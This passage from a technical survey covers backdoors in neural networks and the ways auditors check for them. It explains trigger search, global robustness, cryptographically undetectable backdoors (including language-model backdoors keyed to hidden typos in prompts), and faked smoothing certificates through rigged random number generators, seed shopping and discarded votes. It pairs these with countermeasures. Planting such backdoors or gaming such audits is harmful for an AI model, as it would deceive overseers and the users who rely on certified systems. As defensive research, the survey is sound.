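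The method can also find triggers. Pham and Sun poisoned the training data of 45 networks with a white 3 × 3 square. The backdoor worked in 33 of them, and in all 33 the search recovered the exact square. The search also found patches for two target labels in an unpoisoned network, each with a success rate of at least 80%, so finding a trigger doesn't prove that anyone planted it.

The one-pixel trigger above fits under a 3 × 3 patch, so this check should refuse to clear that network for the label 0. A submitter who knows the specification can avoid it in several ways:

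- Two white pixels in opposite corners don't fit under one small patch. The auditor can choose a patch large enough to cover both, but the bounds then become looser and the check may reach no verdict.
- The backdoor in the roundoff attack moves each label up by one, so no single label receives most of the triggered images. Pham and Sun describe a variant that examines images of one true class at a time, which covers this case if the auditor thinks to run it.
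- An extra condition in the switch can keep the success rate just below $\theta$.
- The trigger can differ from image to image, for example as a reflection that blends into the photograph. Pham and Sun leave such triggers out of scope in general.

A single verifier run can decide whether every image carrying one fixed trigger gets the target label, but a patch of nine pixels with 256 grey levels each allows $2^{72}$ triggers, or about $5 \times 10^{21}$, too many to check one by one. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, proves that finding a trigger whose pixels come from a finite set of values is $\Sigma_2^P$-complete, one level above robustness verification in the polynomial hierarchy. Unless that hierarchy collapses, which most complexity theorists doubt, no complete method can keep the number of verifier runs polynomial in the size of the problem.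 This result concerns the worst case, unlike the results on backdoors hidden by cryptography, and many individual networks may be easy to check.

Wurm's definition requires a trigger to work on every input in a stated region. If the region is the whole image space, the submitter can escape the definition by making the trigger fail on a single meaningless image. Pham and Sun avoid this problem by measuring success on test images, but this makes their verdict only statistical.

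A search that lets the trigger's pixels take values between the permitted ones can raise false alarms. Wurm gives an example of a network that has no trigger at 0 or 1 but appears to have one at 0.5, much like the halfway point in the logic-puzzle networks. Wurm suggests this as a reason why gradient-based detectors report triggers that nobody planted.

### Robustness around every input

Global robustness drops the test images altogether and compares every pair of nearby inputs. Requiring the same label for every pair within ε is too strict, because any classifier with at least two labels has a decision boundary, and inputs on either side of it can be as close as one likes. Researchers therefore exclude inputs on which the network is unsure. Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, propose the following version, where conf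 is the probability that the network assigns to its chosen label:

$$|x - y| \le \varepsilon,\ \ \text{conf}(x) > \tau,\ \ \text{conf}(y) > \tau \ \Rightarrow\ \text{label}(x) = \text{label}(y).$$

An older, stricter version requires confidence only at $x$. Athavale and colleagues consider the weaker version reasonable if the system already rejects low-confidence answers or passes them to a person.

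Global robustness is hard to verify because the region is so large. *Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) explains that bounds adequate over a small ball become much looser over a global region. The verifier also has to follow two inputs at once. Athavale and colleagues' tool, TwoSafe, computes a separate bound on the difference between the two runs, which is tighter than subtracting one range from the other. The previous tool handled at most 15 ReLUs. The table shows the lowest confidence threshold $\tau$ at which TwoSafe proved the property within two hours.

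| Network | Inputs | ReLUs | ε | Lowest $\tau$ proved | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particle classifier | 16 | 80 | 0.001 | 0.8 | 58 s |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 300 | 0.001 | 0.6 | 6,914 s |
| Activity recognition | 561 | 500 | 0.001 | 0.6 | 11 s |
| Activity recognition | 561 | 500 | 0.01 | 0.9 | 11 s |

At ε = 0.1, checking global robustness would expose the one-pixel switch without having to guess the trigger, because moving the corner pixel from 0.5 to 0.6 adds 400 points to the score for 0 and turns a confident 7 into a confident 0. But the submitter can make the switch gentler. Suppose it adds $40s$ instead of $4000s$, and the score for 7 is normally 10 points above the score for 0 on an image of a 7. A white corner pixel then puts 0 ahead by 10 points, so the backdoor still works. A confidence of 99% requires a lead of at least $\ln(0.99/0.01)$, or about 4.6 points, so going from a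 confident 7 to a confident 0 requires a swing of about 9.2 points. The corner pixel has to move by 0.23 to produce that swing, so no pair of images within 0.1 violates the property if only that pixel changes.

Most rows of the table use an ε of 0.001, at which even the original switch contributes only 4 points to the swing. Global robustness limits how abruptly a confident label can change, but the attacker can move the corner pixel all the way from 0 to 1.

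Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen allow larger changes of a specified kind, such as shifting the image or blacking out part of it. Their tool, VHAGaR, searches for the smallest lead in score over the runner-up class that guarantees the change won't alter the label of any possible image, including noise. For one MNIST network, it found the exact lead above which blacking out a 3 × 3 square in the centre can't turn a 2 into a 3. Sampling images gave a figure only a third as high because it missed the worst cases. An auditor who specified "whiten the corner pixel" as the change would find the backdoor, but one who checked only black squares in the centre would miss it.

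### Properties of the whole input domain

Networks with few inputs allow a more direct specification. The ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks take five numbers describing the aircraft's state and recommend a manoeuvre. Engineers can state which recommendations are acceptable over whole ranges of these numbers, without choosing reference points, whereas nobody can write a comparable rule for which arrangements of 784 pixels are a 7. If the engineers' rules covered every possible state, a backdoor could only switch between recommendations they had already accepted.

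Checking the whole input space takes a lot of computation, even with five inputs. The ACAS Xu result in the table covers only a box in which three of the inputs are restricted to intervals at most 0.08 wide, on a scale from −1 to 1. The check would miss a trigger outside that box, even though the property is called "global".

Some useful rules don't require a correct answer for each input. In credit scoring, for instance, a regulator may require that a risk score never falls when a risk factor rises. Wurm shows that checking this for a ReLU network is in the same complexity class as verifying robustness, so existing solvers can do it. The rule excludes any backdoor that lowers an applicant's score for having more debt, but not one that lowers the score for a particular postcode, because the score can still rise with debt within that postcode.

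## Backdoors hidden by cryptography

Wurm's result shows that some networks must be hard to check for triggers, but a submitter needs a way to produce one. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) uses a cryptographic scheme to build backdoors that nobody can find without a secret key unless they can break the scheme.

In one example, a bank pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company keeps a key that lets it get any application approved by changing a few details, such as the last digits of the requested amount. It could sell this service to applicants.

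Such a backdoor consists of two programs. One trains the network and outputs the key. The other takes the key and any input, and returns a nearby input that the network labels differently.

### A signature as the trigger

Goldwasser and colleagues begin with a backdoor that uses no cryptography. The submitter divides the network's inputs into $n$ groups and adds neurons that compute, for each group, whether the number of non-negative values is odd (1) or even (0). If the $n$ results match a secret list, the backdoor activates and the sign of one chosen input decides the label.

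Suppose there are three groups and the secret list is 1, 0, 1. An input that gives 1, 0, 0 will match if the sign of any one number in the third group is reversed. In general, at most $n + 1$ numbers have to change sign. A random input matches the list with probability $2^{-n}$, which is about $10^{-617}$ for $n = 2{,}048$, so random testing won't find the backdoor. But the list is stored in the weights, and anyone who reads them can use it.

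A digital signature removes this weakness. The owner of a secret signing key can produce a signature for any message. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but the public key doesn't help them to produce one. The submitter puts only the public key into the network, which treats its input as a message $w$, one bit $y$ and a signature $\sigma$ of $n$ bits:

$$\tilde h(w, y, \sigma) = \begin{cases} (-1)^y & \text{if } \sigma \text{ is a valid signature on } (w, y), \\ h(w, y, \sigma) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

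Here $h$ is the original classifier, with labels 1 and −1. To get a particular label, the submitter sets $y$, signs $(w, y)$ and writes the signature into the last $n$ bits. The rest of the input stays the same. With a suitable signature scheme, the check fits into four layers. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) points out that most backdoor attacks require fine-tuning the network, but this one works on any classifier without fine-tuning.

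The backdoor is black-box undetectable, which means that no efficient test that can only run the network can tell it from the original. Formally, for every polynomial-time test $A$, the difference

$$\left| \Pr[A(h) = 1] - \Pr[A(\tilde h) = 1] \right|$$

is negligible: it shrinks faster than one over any polynomial as the keys get longer. The two networks differ only on inputs that contain a valid signature, and the tester can't forge one. Reading the weights doesn't help with the forgery either, although it may reveal that the network contains a signature check.

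The backdoor is also non-replicable, meaning that seeing many triggered inputs doesn't help someone make new ones, so a customer of the loan service can't set up a rival service. Both properties rest on the assumption that one-way functions exist, which are functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Most of modern cryptography needs this assumption or a stronger one.

Further training removed most of the hardware-triggered backdoors, but it does little to remove these. The signature check returns "invalid" on every input the auditor can produce, so in most versions its weights receive no gradient and don't change. Goldwasser and colleagues also show how to freeze a whole network by running three copies of it and taking a majority vote. Changing any single weight affects at most one copy, which the other two outvote, so every gradient is zero. But an auditor would probably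 notice that training can't change the network at all.

### Hiding the backdoor in random weights

A white-box undetectable backdoor meets the same condition even if the test receives every weight. Goldwasser and colleagues achieved this for random Fourier features, a method that uses a single hidden layer of random neurons. Neuron $i$ computes

$$\phi_i(x) = \cos\left(2\pi (g_i \cdot x + b_i)\right),$$

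where $g_i$ is a list of normally distributed random numbers and $b_i$ is a random shift. Training sets only the output weights, and the label is the sign of the weighted sum.

The submitter picks a secret vector $s$ and draws every $g_i$ so that $g_i \cdot s$ is very close to a whole number plus one half. Adding $s$ to any input then shifts each cosine by an odd number of half-periods, which reverses its sign. For example, if $g_i \cdot x + b_i = 0.1$ and $g_i \cdot s = 3.5$, the neuron outputs about 0.81 at $x$ and about −0.81 at $x + s$. Since every neuron changes sign, their weighted sum does too, whatever the output weights are, and the label flips.

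The vectors $g_i$ lie in thin parallel layers, known as "Gaussian pancakes". To someone who doesn't know $s$, they look like ordinary random vectors. Distinguishing them from ordinary random vectors is a form of the Continuous Learning With Errors problem. An efficient solution to this problem would let quantum computers efficiently solve certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers assume that these lattice problems are hard even for quantum computers and base post-quantum encryption on them. A similar backdoor for ReLU networks with one random hidden layer relies on the difficulty of sparse PCA, the problem of finding a few coordinates that together vary more than they should.

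The submitter can follow the prescribed training method on the prescribed data and tamper only with the random numbers. But the trigger is replicable, because anyone who has both $x$ and $x + s$ can subtract one from the other to find the key $s$.

The trigger is also large. For $d$ inputs and any constant $c$, it changes at most $d^{1/c}$ of them and has a Euclidean length of $2d^{1/(2c)}$. With a million inputs and $c = 3$, that is 100 inputs and a length of 20, which means changing each of those inputs by about 2. If the inputs are pixels between 0 and 1, this is far outside the balls that verifiers usually check. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) raise a more serious objection in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*. They report that someone without the key can efficiently find better adversarial examples for these networks than the backdoor provides. The networks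 are therefore not robust even against outsiders, and the key gives the submitter no real advantage.

### Obfuscated networks and language models

In *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024), Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues combine the advantages of the two constructions. They assume that suppliers obfuscate their networks before release, perhaps to protect trade secrets. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it behaves the same but nobody can understand it. An honest supplier would train a network, convert it to a circuit of logic gates, obfuscate the circuit and convert it back to a network. A dishonest supplier would do the same but add a backdoor just before the obfuscation.

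The method relies on indistinguishability obfuscation, which guarantees that if two circuits have the same size and compute the same function, nobody can efficiently tell their obfuscated versions apart. This guarantee seems too weak to hide a backdoor, because a backdoored circuit doesn't compute the same function as a clean one. Kalavasis and colleagues get around this with a pseudorandom generator, a function that stretches a short random string, the seed, into one twice as long that looks random. Their switch turns on only if the input contains a valid signature and a seed that the generator turns into a stored string $T$. The argument has two steps:

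1. Suppose $T$ is truly random. With seeds of 128 bits, the generator has at most $2^{128}$ outputs among $2^{256}$ possible strings, so $T$ is almost certainly not one of them. The switch can then never turn on, and the circuit computes the same function as the clean one. Obfuscation makes the two indistinguishable.
2. Now suppose the submitter picks a secret seed and stores the generator's output as $T$. The switch works, but nobody can efficiently tell this $T$ from a random one. The working backdoor is therefore indistinguishable from the dead one, and so from the clean circuit.

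The seed and signature go into the low-order digits of the input numbers, so the submitter can make the change to each number as small as it likes. The trigger therefore fits inside a robustness ball of any radius.

| Construction | Which networks | Hidden from someone who reads the weights | Non-replicable | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signature check | Any | No guarantee | Yes | One-way functions |
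| Random Fourier features | One hidden layer of random cosines | Yes | No | Lattice problems are hard for quantum computers |
| Obfuscated signature check | Any, if honest suppliers also obfuscate | Yes | Yes | One-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation |

For language models, Kalavasis and colleagues hide the seed in the wording of a prompt. In a simple version, a correctly spelled word stands for 0 and a common typo for 1. If the hidden message is the right seed, a malicious model runs instead of the honest one. They assume that there is a reliable way to hide messages in text. They also leave out the signature, so this version isn't proved to be non-replicable.

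Kalavasis and colleagues call their constructions "purely theoretical", and Bogdanov and colleagues describe this kind of obfuscation as far from practical. Two simple countermeasures are adding noise to the input, which destroys its low-order digits, and using a second language model to correct the typos. Kalavasis and colleagues expect that attackers could adapt to both. An authority could also refuse obfuscated networks, which would rule out this construction but exclude honest suppliers who obfuscate.

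### What different checkers would report

Goldwasser and colleagues' conclusion about certifying robustness applies to any training method that produces only networks without adversarial examples. If someone can plant an undetectable backdoor in the method's networks, the resulting classifier has an adversarial example near every input, but no efficient test can tell it from a robust one. Nobody has shown that every practical training method allows a white-box undetectable backdoor, so this condition may not always hold.

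If a network has a signature trigger in the low-order digits, every ball contains a counterexample, but accuracy tests, random sampling and PGD don't find any. The hidden counterexamples in SoundnessBench survived a particular set of strong attacks, whereas any efficient attack that found this trigger would have forged a signature. A tool that answers "verified" after an unsuccessful search, as SobolBox does, would therefore pass the network.

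A sound verifier can't certify the backdoored network as robust on the ball, because some input in the ball turns the backdoor on. A verifier that uses bound propagation returns "unknown", since its bounds have to allow for that input. A complete verifier would eventually have to return a counterexample containing a valid signature. To find one, its MILP or branch-and-bound search would have to break the signature scheme, so in practice it runs out of time.

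That assumes the verifier is sound in practice. To read the twentieth binary digit of a pixel, the network must respond to a change of $2^{-20}$, or about $10^{-6}$, the size of Gurobi's default tolerance. Numerical error could make a solver miss the switch, as in the roundoff attack, and wrongly report "verified". If the submitter instead puts the signature where it requires large changes to the input, the trigger may lie outside the ball, and then "verified" can be correct.

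### What a timeout means

A timeout gives an authority only weak evidence of a backdoor, because verifiers also time out on networks without one. On the Vision Transformer benchmark at VNN-COMP 2025, the best tool left 75 of 200 claims unverified, or 37.5%. Suppose a verifier fails to reach a verdict at this rate for networks without backdoors, and always fails for networks with them. A single timeout then multiplies the odds of a backdoor by about 2.7. If one submitted network in 1,000 has a backdoor, a timeout raises the probability that a network has one to only about one in 375.

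Several timeouts on the same network are stronger evidence, because this backdoor affects every input. A "verified" verdict from a sound verifier proves that ball contains no trigger, so a network that never gets a "verified" verdict looks suspicious. But a network without a backdoor may also never get one if it is too large for the verifier. The submitter can also restrict the backdoor to a tenth of the inputs, using a neuron that visibly disables the signature check on the rest. The share of verified claims would then fall only from 62.5% to about 56%.

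If the backdoor is white-box undetectable, timeouts reveal practically nothing. A verifier with a polynomial time limit is itself an efficient test, so it must time out about equally often on clean and backdoored networks. Otherwise, counting timeouts would detect the backdoor. For a sound verifier $V$ and a ball that contains a trigger in the backdoored network $\tilde h$,

$$\Pr[V \text{ verifies } h] \le \Pr[V \text{ verifies } \tilde h] + \text{negligible} = \text{negligible}.$$

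The verifier never certifies the backdoored network, so it can almost never certify the clean one. Honest suppliers who obfuscate their networks therefore could not get a robustness proof from any efficient sound verifier.

The same inequality also helps the authority. If an efficient, sound verifier certifies a good share of the networks that a training method produces, nobody can plant an undetectable backdoor of this kind in those networks, because the missing certificates would reveal it. An authority can reasonably require networks that its verifier can handle, such as those trained with CROWN-IBP. It can also refuse a certificate after a timeout without accusing the supplier of fraud. This policy is hardest on honest suppliers whose networks are too large to verify.

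### Different inputs, nearly identical outputs

Bogdanov and colleagues build a backdoor without using obfuscation, and it is hard to detect even with unlimited computing power. The key gives the submitter a distant input with almost the same output, rather than a small change that flips the label. In a system that compares faces, this might produce a false match.

The network's first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses $n$ inputs to $m$ numbers. The submitter picks a secret vector $z$ of ones and minus ones, then draws each row $a$ of the matrix so that $a \cdot z$ is almost zero. In an ordinary random matrix, $a \cdot z$ would typically be about $\sqrt{n}$. The backdoor can shrink this by a factor of roughly $2^{n/m}$, or about a million if the layer compresses 20 to 1. The first layer's outputs for $x$ and $x + z$ are therefore nearly the same. Under standard assumptions about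 lattices, nobody without $z$ can efficiently find a comparable pair of inputs.

The proof requires whole-number inputs in a limited range, and later layers that neither magnify nor shrink differences too much. The concealment is also less complete than "undetectable" suggests. The best test's advantage over guessing is at most about $\sqrt{m/n}$, ignoring logarithmic factors, which is about 0.22 at 20-to-1 compression. This bound becomes small only with much stronger compression.

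A local robustness verifier doesn't check for this failure because it never compares distant inputs. In a small experiment with a network trained on Fashion MNIST, Bogdanov and colleagues used the key to alter a picture of an ankle boot. The network's outputs for the original and altered pictures were much closer together than its outputs for the original and another boot. They also mention two other constructions from 2026 that target more practical image classifiers. One plants a backdoor in a pre-trained classifier and relies on the difficulty of sparse PCA. The other survived several defences in experiments.

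### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) explains how a customer can remove a backdoor that nobody can detect, and compares this to washing your hands without first checking for germs. The method comes from work in the 1980s on programs that correct their own errors.

Suppose a program adds and subtracts whole numbers modulo 100 but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To compute 37 + 45, the user picks a random number, say 80, and asks for 37 + 80, which is 17, and 45 − 80, which is 65. The user then asks for 17 + 65 and gets 82, the right answer. Each of the three answers has about a 15% chance of being wrong, so the final result is right more than half the time. Repeating this with new random numbers and taking the most common result makes an error very unlikely. A backdoor that affects only 37 + 45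 has almost no effect, because the user never asks that question directly.

The same idea works for a network if the true answers follow a suitable pattern. For example, if the correct score is a linear function $f$ with no constant term, then $f(x) = f(x + u) - f(u)$ for any $u$. The defender can then estimate $f(x)$ by combining the network's answers at random points, without querying it at $x$. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues choose the points so that each point on its own looks like a typical input, where an accurate network is usually right.

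The proofs cover two kinds of task. If the true labels are close to a "Fourier-heavy" function, a class that includes shallow decision trees and functions of only a few inputs, the defender can build a complete clean model. If the true scores are close to a linear or polynomial function, the defender can correct the answer for one input at a time, which takes less computation. The defender only needs to run the network and doesn't have to assume anything about how the submitter built it. The corrected answers are guaranteed to be accurate on average, though not for every input, and essentially the same whether or not the network had a backdoor.

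In 2022, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues had proposed a simpler defence, which adds random noise to the input many times and averages the network's outputs. This works if the true scores vary smoothly and the noise is much larger than the trigger. But a submitter who knows the noise level can use a larger trigger, or encode the signature so that it survives the noise. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues add that a submitter who targets a particular input can corrupt the network's answers at all points near that input, so their average is also wrong. Their own method avoids this by querying points far from the input.

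They also show that no such method can work without some assumption about the data. For image classifiers, the assumptions are hard to justify because nobody knows the true labelling rule. Even where the method applies, the customer has to deploy the correction procedure along with the network, and a verdict about the original network doesn't apply to the two together.

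## Certificates that depend on random numbers the model owner chooses

Like the self-correction method, randomised smoothing combines a network's answers at random points, but it also gives each result a certified radius. The radius depends on the random numbers, so an owner who controls them can get a false certificate without changing the network.

Smoothing works on networks that are too large for the verifiers described so far. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter used it to certify a classifier of full-resolution ImageNet photographs, which no other certified defence could do at the time. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) still describes it as scaling to larger models and datasets than verification does.

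### From votes to a radius

The owner starts with any classifier $f$ and adds Gaussian (normally distributed) noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel. The smoothed classifier $g$ returns the label that $f$ is most likely to give to such a noisy copy. Suppose the leading label has a probability of at least $p_A$ and every other label has at most $p_B$. Cohen and colleagues prove that $g$ keeps its label within the Euclidean distance

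$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right).$$

Here $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal random variable is below $z$, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is its inverse, so $\Phi^{-1}(0.5) = 0$ and $\Phi^{-1}(0.99) \approx 2.33$.

Moving the image by a distance $d$ moves every noisy copy by the same distance. In the worst case, the boundary of $f$ is a flat surface at right angles to the move, and the leading label's share drops to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - d/\sigma)$. With two labels, that label keeps its majority as long as $d$ is less than $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$.

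Nobody can calculate $p_A$ exactly for a neural network, so the certifier estimates it from votes. Take $\sigma = 0.25$ and a picture of a 7:

1. The certifier classifies 100 noisy copies and takes the most common label, 7, as its candidate.
2. It classifies 100,000 fresh copies. Suppose 99,000 of them come out as 7.
3. It computes a lower bound on the true share with the Clopper–Pearson method, which overestimates the share with a probability of at most $\alpha = 0.001$. The bound here is about 0.989.
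4. It sets $p_B$ to $1 - 0.989 = 0.011$. The formula then simplifies to $R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A) = 0.25 \times 2.29$, or about 0.573.

If the bound is one half or less, the certifier abstains. The certificate applies to $g$, so a customer who runs $f$ without the noise and the vote gets no guarantee.

The error rate of 0.001 depends on two assumptions that a hostile owner can break. The noise has to be Gaussian with the stated $\sigma$, and the votes have to come from a single draw, independent of the result. An owner who discards unwelcome draws violates the second assumption even if every draw is Gaussian.

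### Altering the generator

The crudest way to break the first assumption is to report $\sigma = 0.5$ while adding noise with $\sigma = 0.25$. This doubles the certified radius without changing any votes, but anyone who measures the noise will notice. Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023), in *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*, instead hid the change inside the random number generator.

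The attacks altered PCG64, the default random number generator in the numerical library NumPy. PCG64 produces 64-bit integers, which NumPy converts into Gaussian noise by dividing the normal curve into horizontal slices. Eight bits select a slice, one sets the sign, and the other 55 set the position within the slice. One attack changes the sign bit to make some negative numbers positive. Another occasionally halves the slice number, which pulls the noise towards zero. A third, which skews the 55 position bits, had much less effect.

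Dahiya and colleagues certified 500 CIFAR-10 images using 10,000 noisy copies of each. The table covers images that kept their label under the attack. Its "one in five" rates are inferred from the published test results.

| Change to the generator | Radius inflated more than 1.5 times | Largest inflation | Normality test, p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every negative number made positive | 28% of images | 81.2 times | $3 \times 10^{-44}$ |
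| One negative number in five made positive | 9% | 18.1 times | $2 \times 10^{-6}$ |
| Slice number always halved | 26% | 40.7 times | $5 \times 10^{-24}$ |
| Slice number halved one time in five | 7% | 6.1 times | 0.045 |

The 81-fold figure in the paper's abstract is less alarming than it sounds because that image's honest radius must have been below 0.01. With 10,000 copies and $\sigma = 0.25$, the certifier can't issue a radius above about 0.80. An inflated radius also doesn't guarantee that an adversarial example exists inside it. When Cohen and colleagues attacked a smoothed ImageNet classifier, they succeeded on 17% of images at 1.5 times the certified radius and on 53% at twice the radius.

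### What the randomness tests miss

The US standards institute NIST publishes a suite of 15 tests for random number generators. Dahiya and colleagues ran it 1,000 times on each altered generator, with a million bits per run. Both of the subtler generators passed six tests at the rate NIST expects of a good generator: block frequency, longest run, matrix rank, universal, serial and linear complexity. Both failed the plain frequency test, which counts ones and zeros, in about 70% of runs.

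Whether the test detects the attack depends heavily on the number of bits tested. A million bits make 15,625 numbers, about half of them negative. If the attack makes one in five of the negative numbers positive, about 1,560 ones become zeros. Chance alone typically moves the count of ones by about 500, so the test usually detects the attack. With 100,000 bits, the attack changes about 156 bits and chance moves the count by about 158, so the test usually misses it. NIST recommends at least 100 bits for this test, which is less than two of the generator's numbers. The paper's claim that the suite fails to detect the attack is true for short inputs but not for long ones.

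The last column of the table shows results for the Shapiro–Wilk test, which checks whether 5,000 finished noise values look normally distributed. At the usual threshold of 0.01, the test catches every change except the last. Dahiya and colleagues recommend running several normality tests on about 100,000 values, since each catches different attacks.

Such tests help a user whose software supplier or cloud platform has tampered with the generator. *One RNG to Rule Them All* (Prabhu, Gan and Ghodsi, 2026) offers the same user RNGGuard, a tool that finds insecure random functions in a library such as PyTorch and replaces them as the program runs. Neither the tests nor RNGGuard can stop an owner who runs the certification, because the owner can show the auditor a clean generator and use another one for the certificates.

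Even a random number generator that nobody has tampered with doesn't produce exactly Gaussian noise, because the computer rounds it. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) gives an example in which smoothing certifies a radius of 1.26 although there is an adversarial example at distance 0.8. The paper's corrected method needs only a source of fair coin flips. For images with whole-number pixel values, it runs at nearly the same speed, and it gave very similar certificates on the classifiers tested, so an auditor has little reason to accept the uncorrected version.

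### Seed shopping

The same seed always gives the same noise and votes, so an auditor can repeat the calculation. But the owner can try seeds in private and publish the best one. *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2025) uses the term "seed hacking" for the same trick in research papers, where someone picks the few seeds that make a new method look better than it is.

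If each run wrongly certifies with probability 0.001, the chance of at least one false certificate in 1,000 independent runs is

$$1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 0.63.$$

Cohen and colleagues needed 15 seconds per CIFAR-10 image on one graphics card, so 1,000 runs on an image take about four hours.

However, a false certificate here may be only slightly false. If the true share of the votes for the 7 is exactly 99%, the formula supports a radius of 0.5816. A typical run gives 0.573, and the best of 1,000 gives about 0.582. For the radius to be 10% too large, the vote count would have to deviate by about 17 standard deviations, which is too unlikely to find by trying more seeds.

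Luck matters more with fewer copies. With 100 copies, a unanimous vote gives a radius of 0.375. If the true share is 90%, the formula supports a radius of only 0.320, but about one seed in 37,600 still produces a unanimous vote. Trying that many seeds takes under four million classifications, no more than 38 ordinary certificates require at 100,000 copies each. An auditor, rather than the owner, should therefore set the number of copies.

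A whole test set gives the owner more chances. Cohen and colleagues' classifier with $\sigma = 0.25$ was correct and certified at a radius of 0.25 on 61% of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. In the worst case, the other 3,900 images all just miss that radius.

- An honest run then gives about four of them a false certificate.
- An owner who tries 1,000 seeds, each for the entire test set, can expect about 12 in the best run.
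- An owner who may choose a separate seed for each image can get false certificates for about 2,470.

In practice, most of the 3,900 images would miss by far more, so the numbers would be lower. The auditor can easily rule out the third case by requiring one seed for the whole set.

Owners can also choose which votes to count. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (2026) examines the released code of AuditVotes, a published smoothing method, and finds that it discards low-confidence predictions before counting. The radius in the AuditVotes paper uses shares of the remaining votes, but part of its proof uses shares of all the votes. Suppose 40% of the copies are discarded and 99% of the rest have the leading label. Ignoring sampling error, the first calculation gives a radius of 0.58 at $\sigma = 0.25$. The leader has only 59.4% of all the copies and its rivals have at most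 0.6%, so the second calculation gives 0.34. Nothing suggests that the AuditVotes researchers meant to mislead anyone, but a hostile owner could deliberately use the same step to inflate the radius.

### Correcting for repeated attempts

The standard correction for $K$ attempts is to divide the permitted error rate by $K$. The auditor often can't know $K$, but can assume a very large value, such as the $2^{64}$ (about $2 \times 10^{19}$) possible values of a 64-bit seed. The table gives the resulting radii for $\sigma = 0.25$.

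| Attempts allowed for | Error rate per attempt | 99,000 of 100,000 votes | 100 of 100 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10^{-3}$ | 0.573 | 0.375 |
| 1,000 | $10^{-6}$ | 0.568 | 0.283 |
| $2^{64}$ | $5 \times 10^{-23}$ | 0.554 | 0.063 |

With 100,000 copies, allowing for every possible seed costs about 3% of the radius. With 100 copies, it costs most of it.

A test-set result needs a correction even without seed shopping, because each image has its own chance of error. Cohen and colleagues provide a correction for a single run, which lowers the 61% to about 60.8% with 99.9% confidence. Dividing the remaining 0.1% chance of error by 1,000 makes the correction cover the best of 1,000 runs and gives 60.7%.

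These corrections assume that the owner fixed the model before seeing the noise. An owner who knows the seed in advance can train the network on the exact 100,000 noisy copies that the certifier will use. The network may then label all of them correctly and still do badly on fresh noise. Correcting for the number of seeds doesn't account for this. A fixed public seed, such as 0, prevents seed shopping but makes this attack easy.

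### Drawing the seed after the model is fixed

The owner should therefore commit to the model before the seed is chosen, for example by publishing a cryptographic hash, which is a short fingerprint of the file that changes if the file does. The seed should then come from a source the owner can't predict. The hash should also cover the images, $\sigma$, the number of copies and the code that turns the seed into noise, or the owner could still vary those after seeing the seed.

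A public randomness beacon can supply the seed. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff, 2026) uses drand, a network of independent operators that jointly publish a random value every three seconds. Its protocol, NoCherry, selects samples from private datasets, but the same steps would work for smoothing noise. The owner sends the commitment to several independent servers, which record when it arrived. A beacon value published after that determines the draw. The owner can't predict or influence the value unless enough of the beacon's operators collude.

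This alone doesn't prevent repeated attempts. An owner can change the last digit of one weight, commit to the result as a new model and get a new seed. With a thousand such models, the owner again has a 63% chance. Karamuk and colleagues calculate the effect for their own problem, where an owner hides ten bad items among 1,000 and reveals a random tenth of the items. One draw misses all ten bad items with probability 0.35. If the owner secretly makes five draws and uses the best, the probability rises to 0.88.

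The remedy is to agree on a name for the audit beforehand. Each server accepts only one commitment under that name, and at least one of the servers must be honest. The owner could still abandon a bad draw and blame a server failure, so the auditor asks every server what it registered. If a commitment exists, the audit has to use it. However, a real server failure then makes an honest owner fail. In one test, with a relay that lagged behind the beacon, only 39 of 70 submissions reached all three servers in time. An owner can also start again under another name or identity if the auditor accepts one.

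### Noise from the auditor

An auditor who has the model can avoid most of this by drawing the noise and counting the votes themselves. If the owner keeps the model and only answers queries, the auditor can send the noisy copies, but this takes 100,000 queries per image. Dahiya and colleagues warn that the owner's service could replace the auditor's noise with its own.

A classifier can legitimately remove noise from its input, since the theorem holds for any $f$, and some smoothed classifiers openly include a denoiser. But the certificate fails if the service treats the auditor differently from its customers. For example, a service that stores earlier queries could average thousands of noisy copies to recover the original image and then give the same label every time. The votes would no longer be independent, and a customer who sent an altered image would not get the same treatment.

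If neither party trusts the other, both can contribute to the seed. *Robust, Lightweight Locally Differentially Private Histogram Estimation* (2026) does this for differential privacy, which adds noise to data to protect individuals. The client commits to its random share, receives the server's share, and then proves that it used both. Neither side can choose the outcome, but if one side sees the result first, it can still quit, so the rules must count an abandoned run as a failure.

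### Proofs of correct sampling

An owner who wants to keep both the model and the seed secret could supply a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a calculation is correct without revealing its private inputs. Most of the relevant work again comes from differential privacy. *Verifiable Differential Privacy* (2022) gives a protocol in which the party holding the data proves that it generated the noise faithfully. *PAC to the Future* (2026) uses a fixed calculation to derive Gaussian noise from a seed, so that a proof can cover this calculation.

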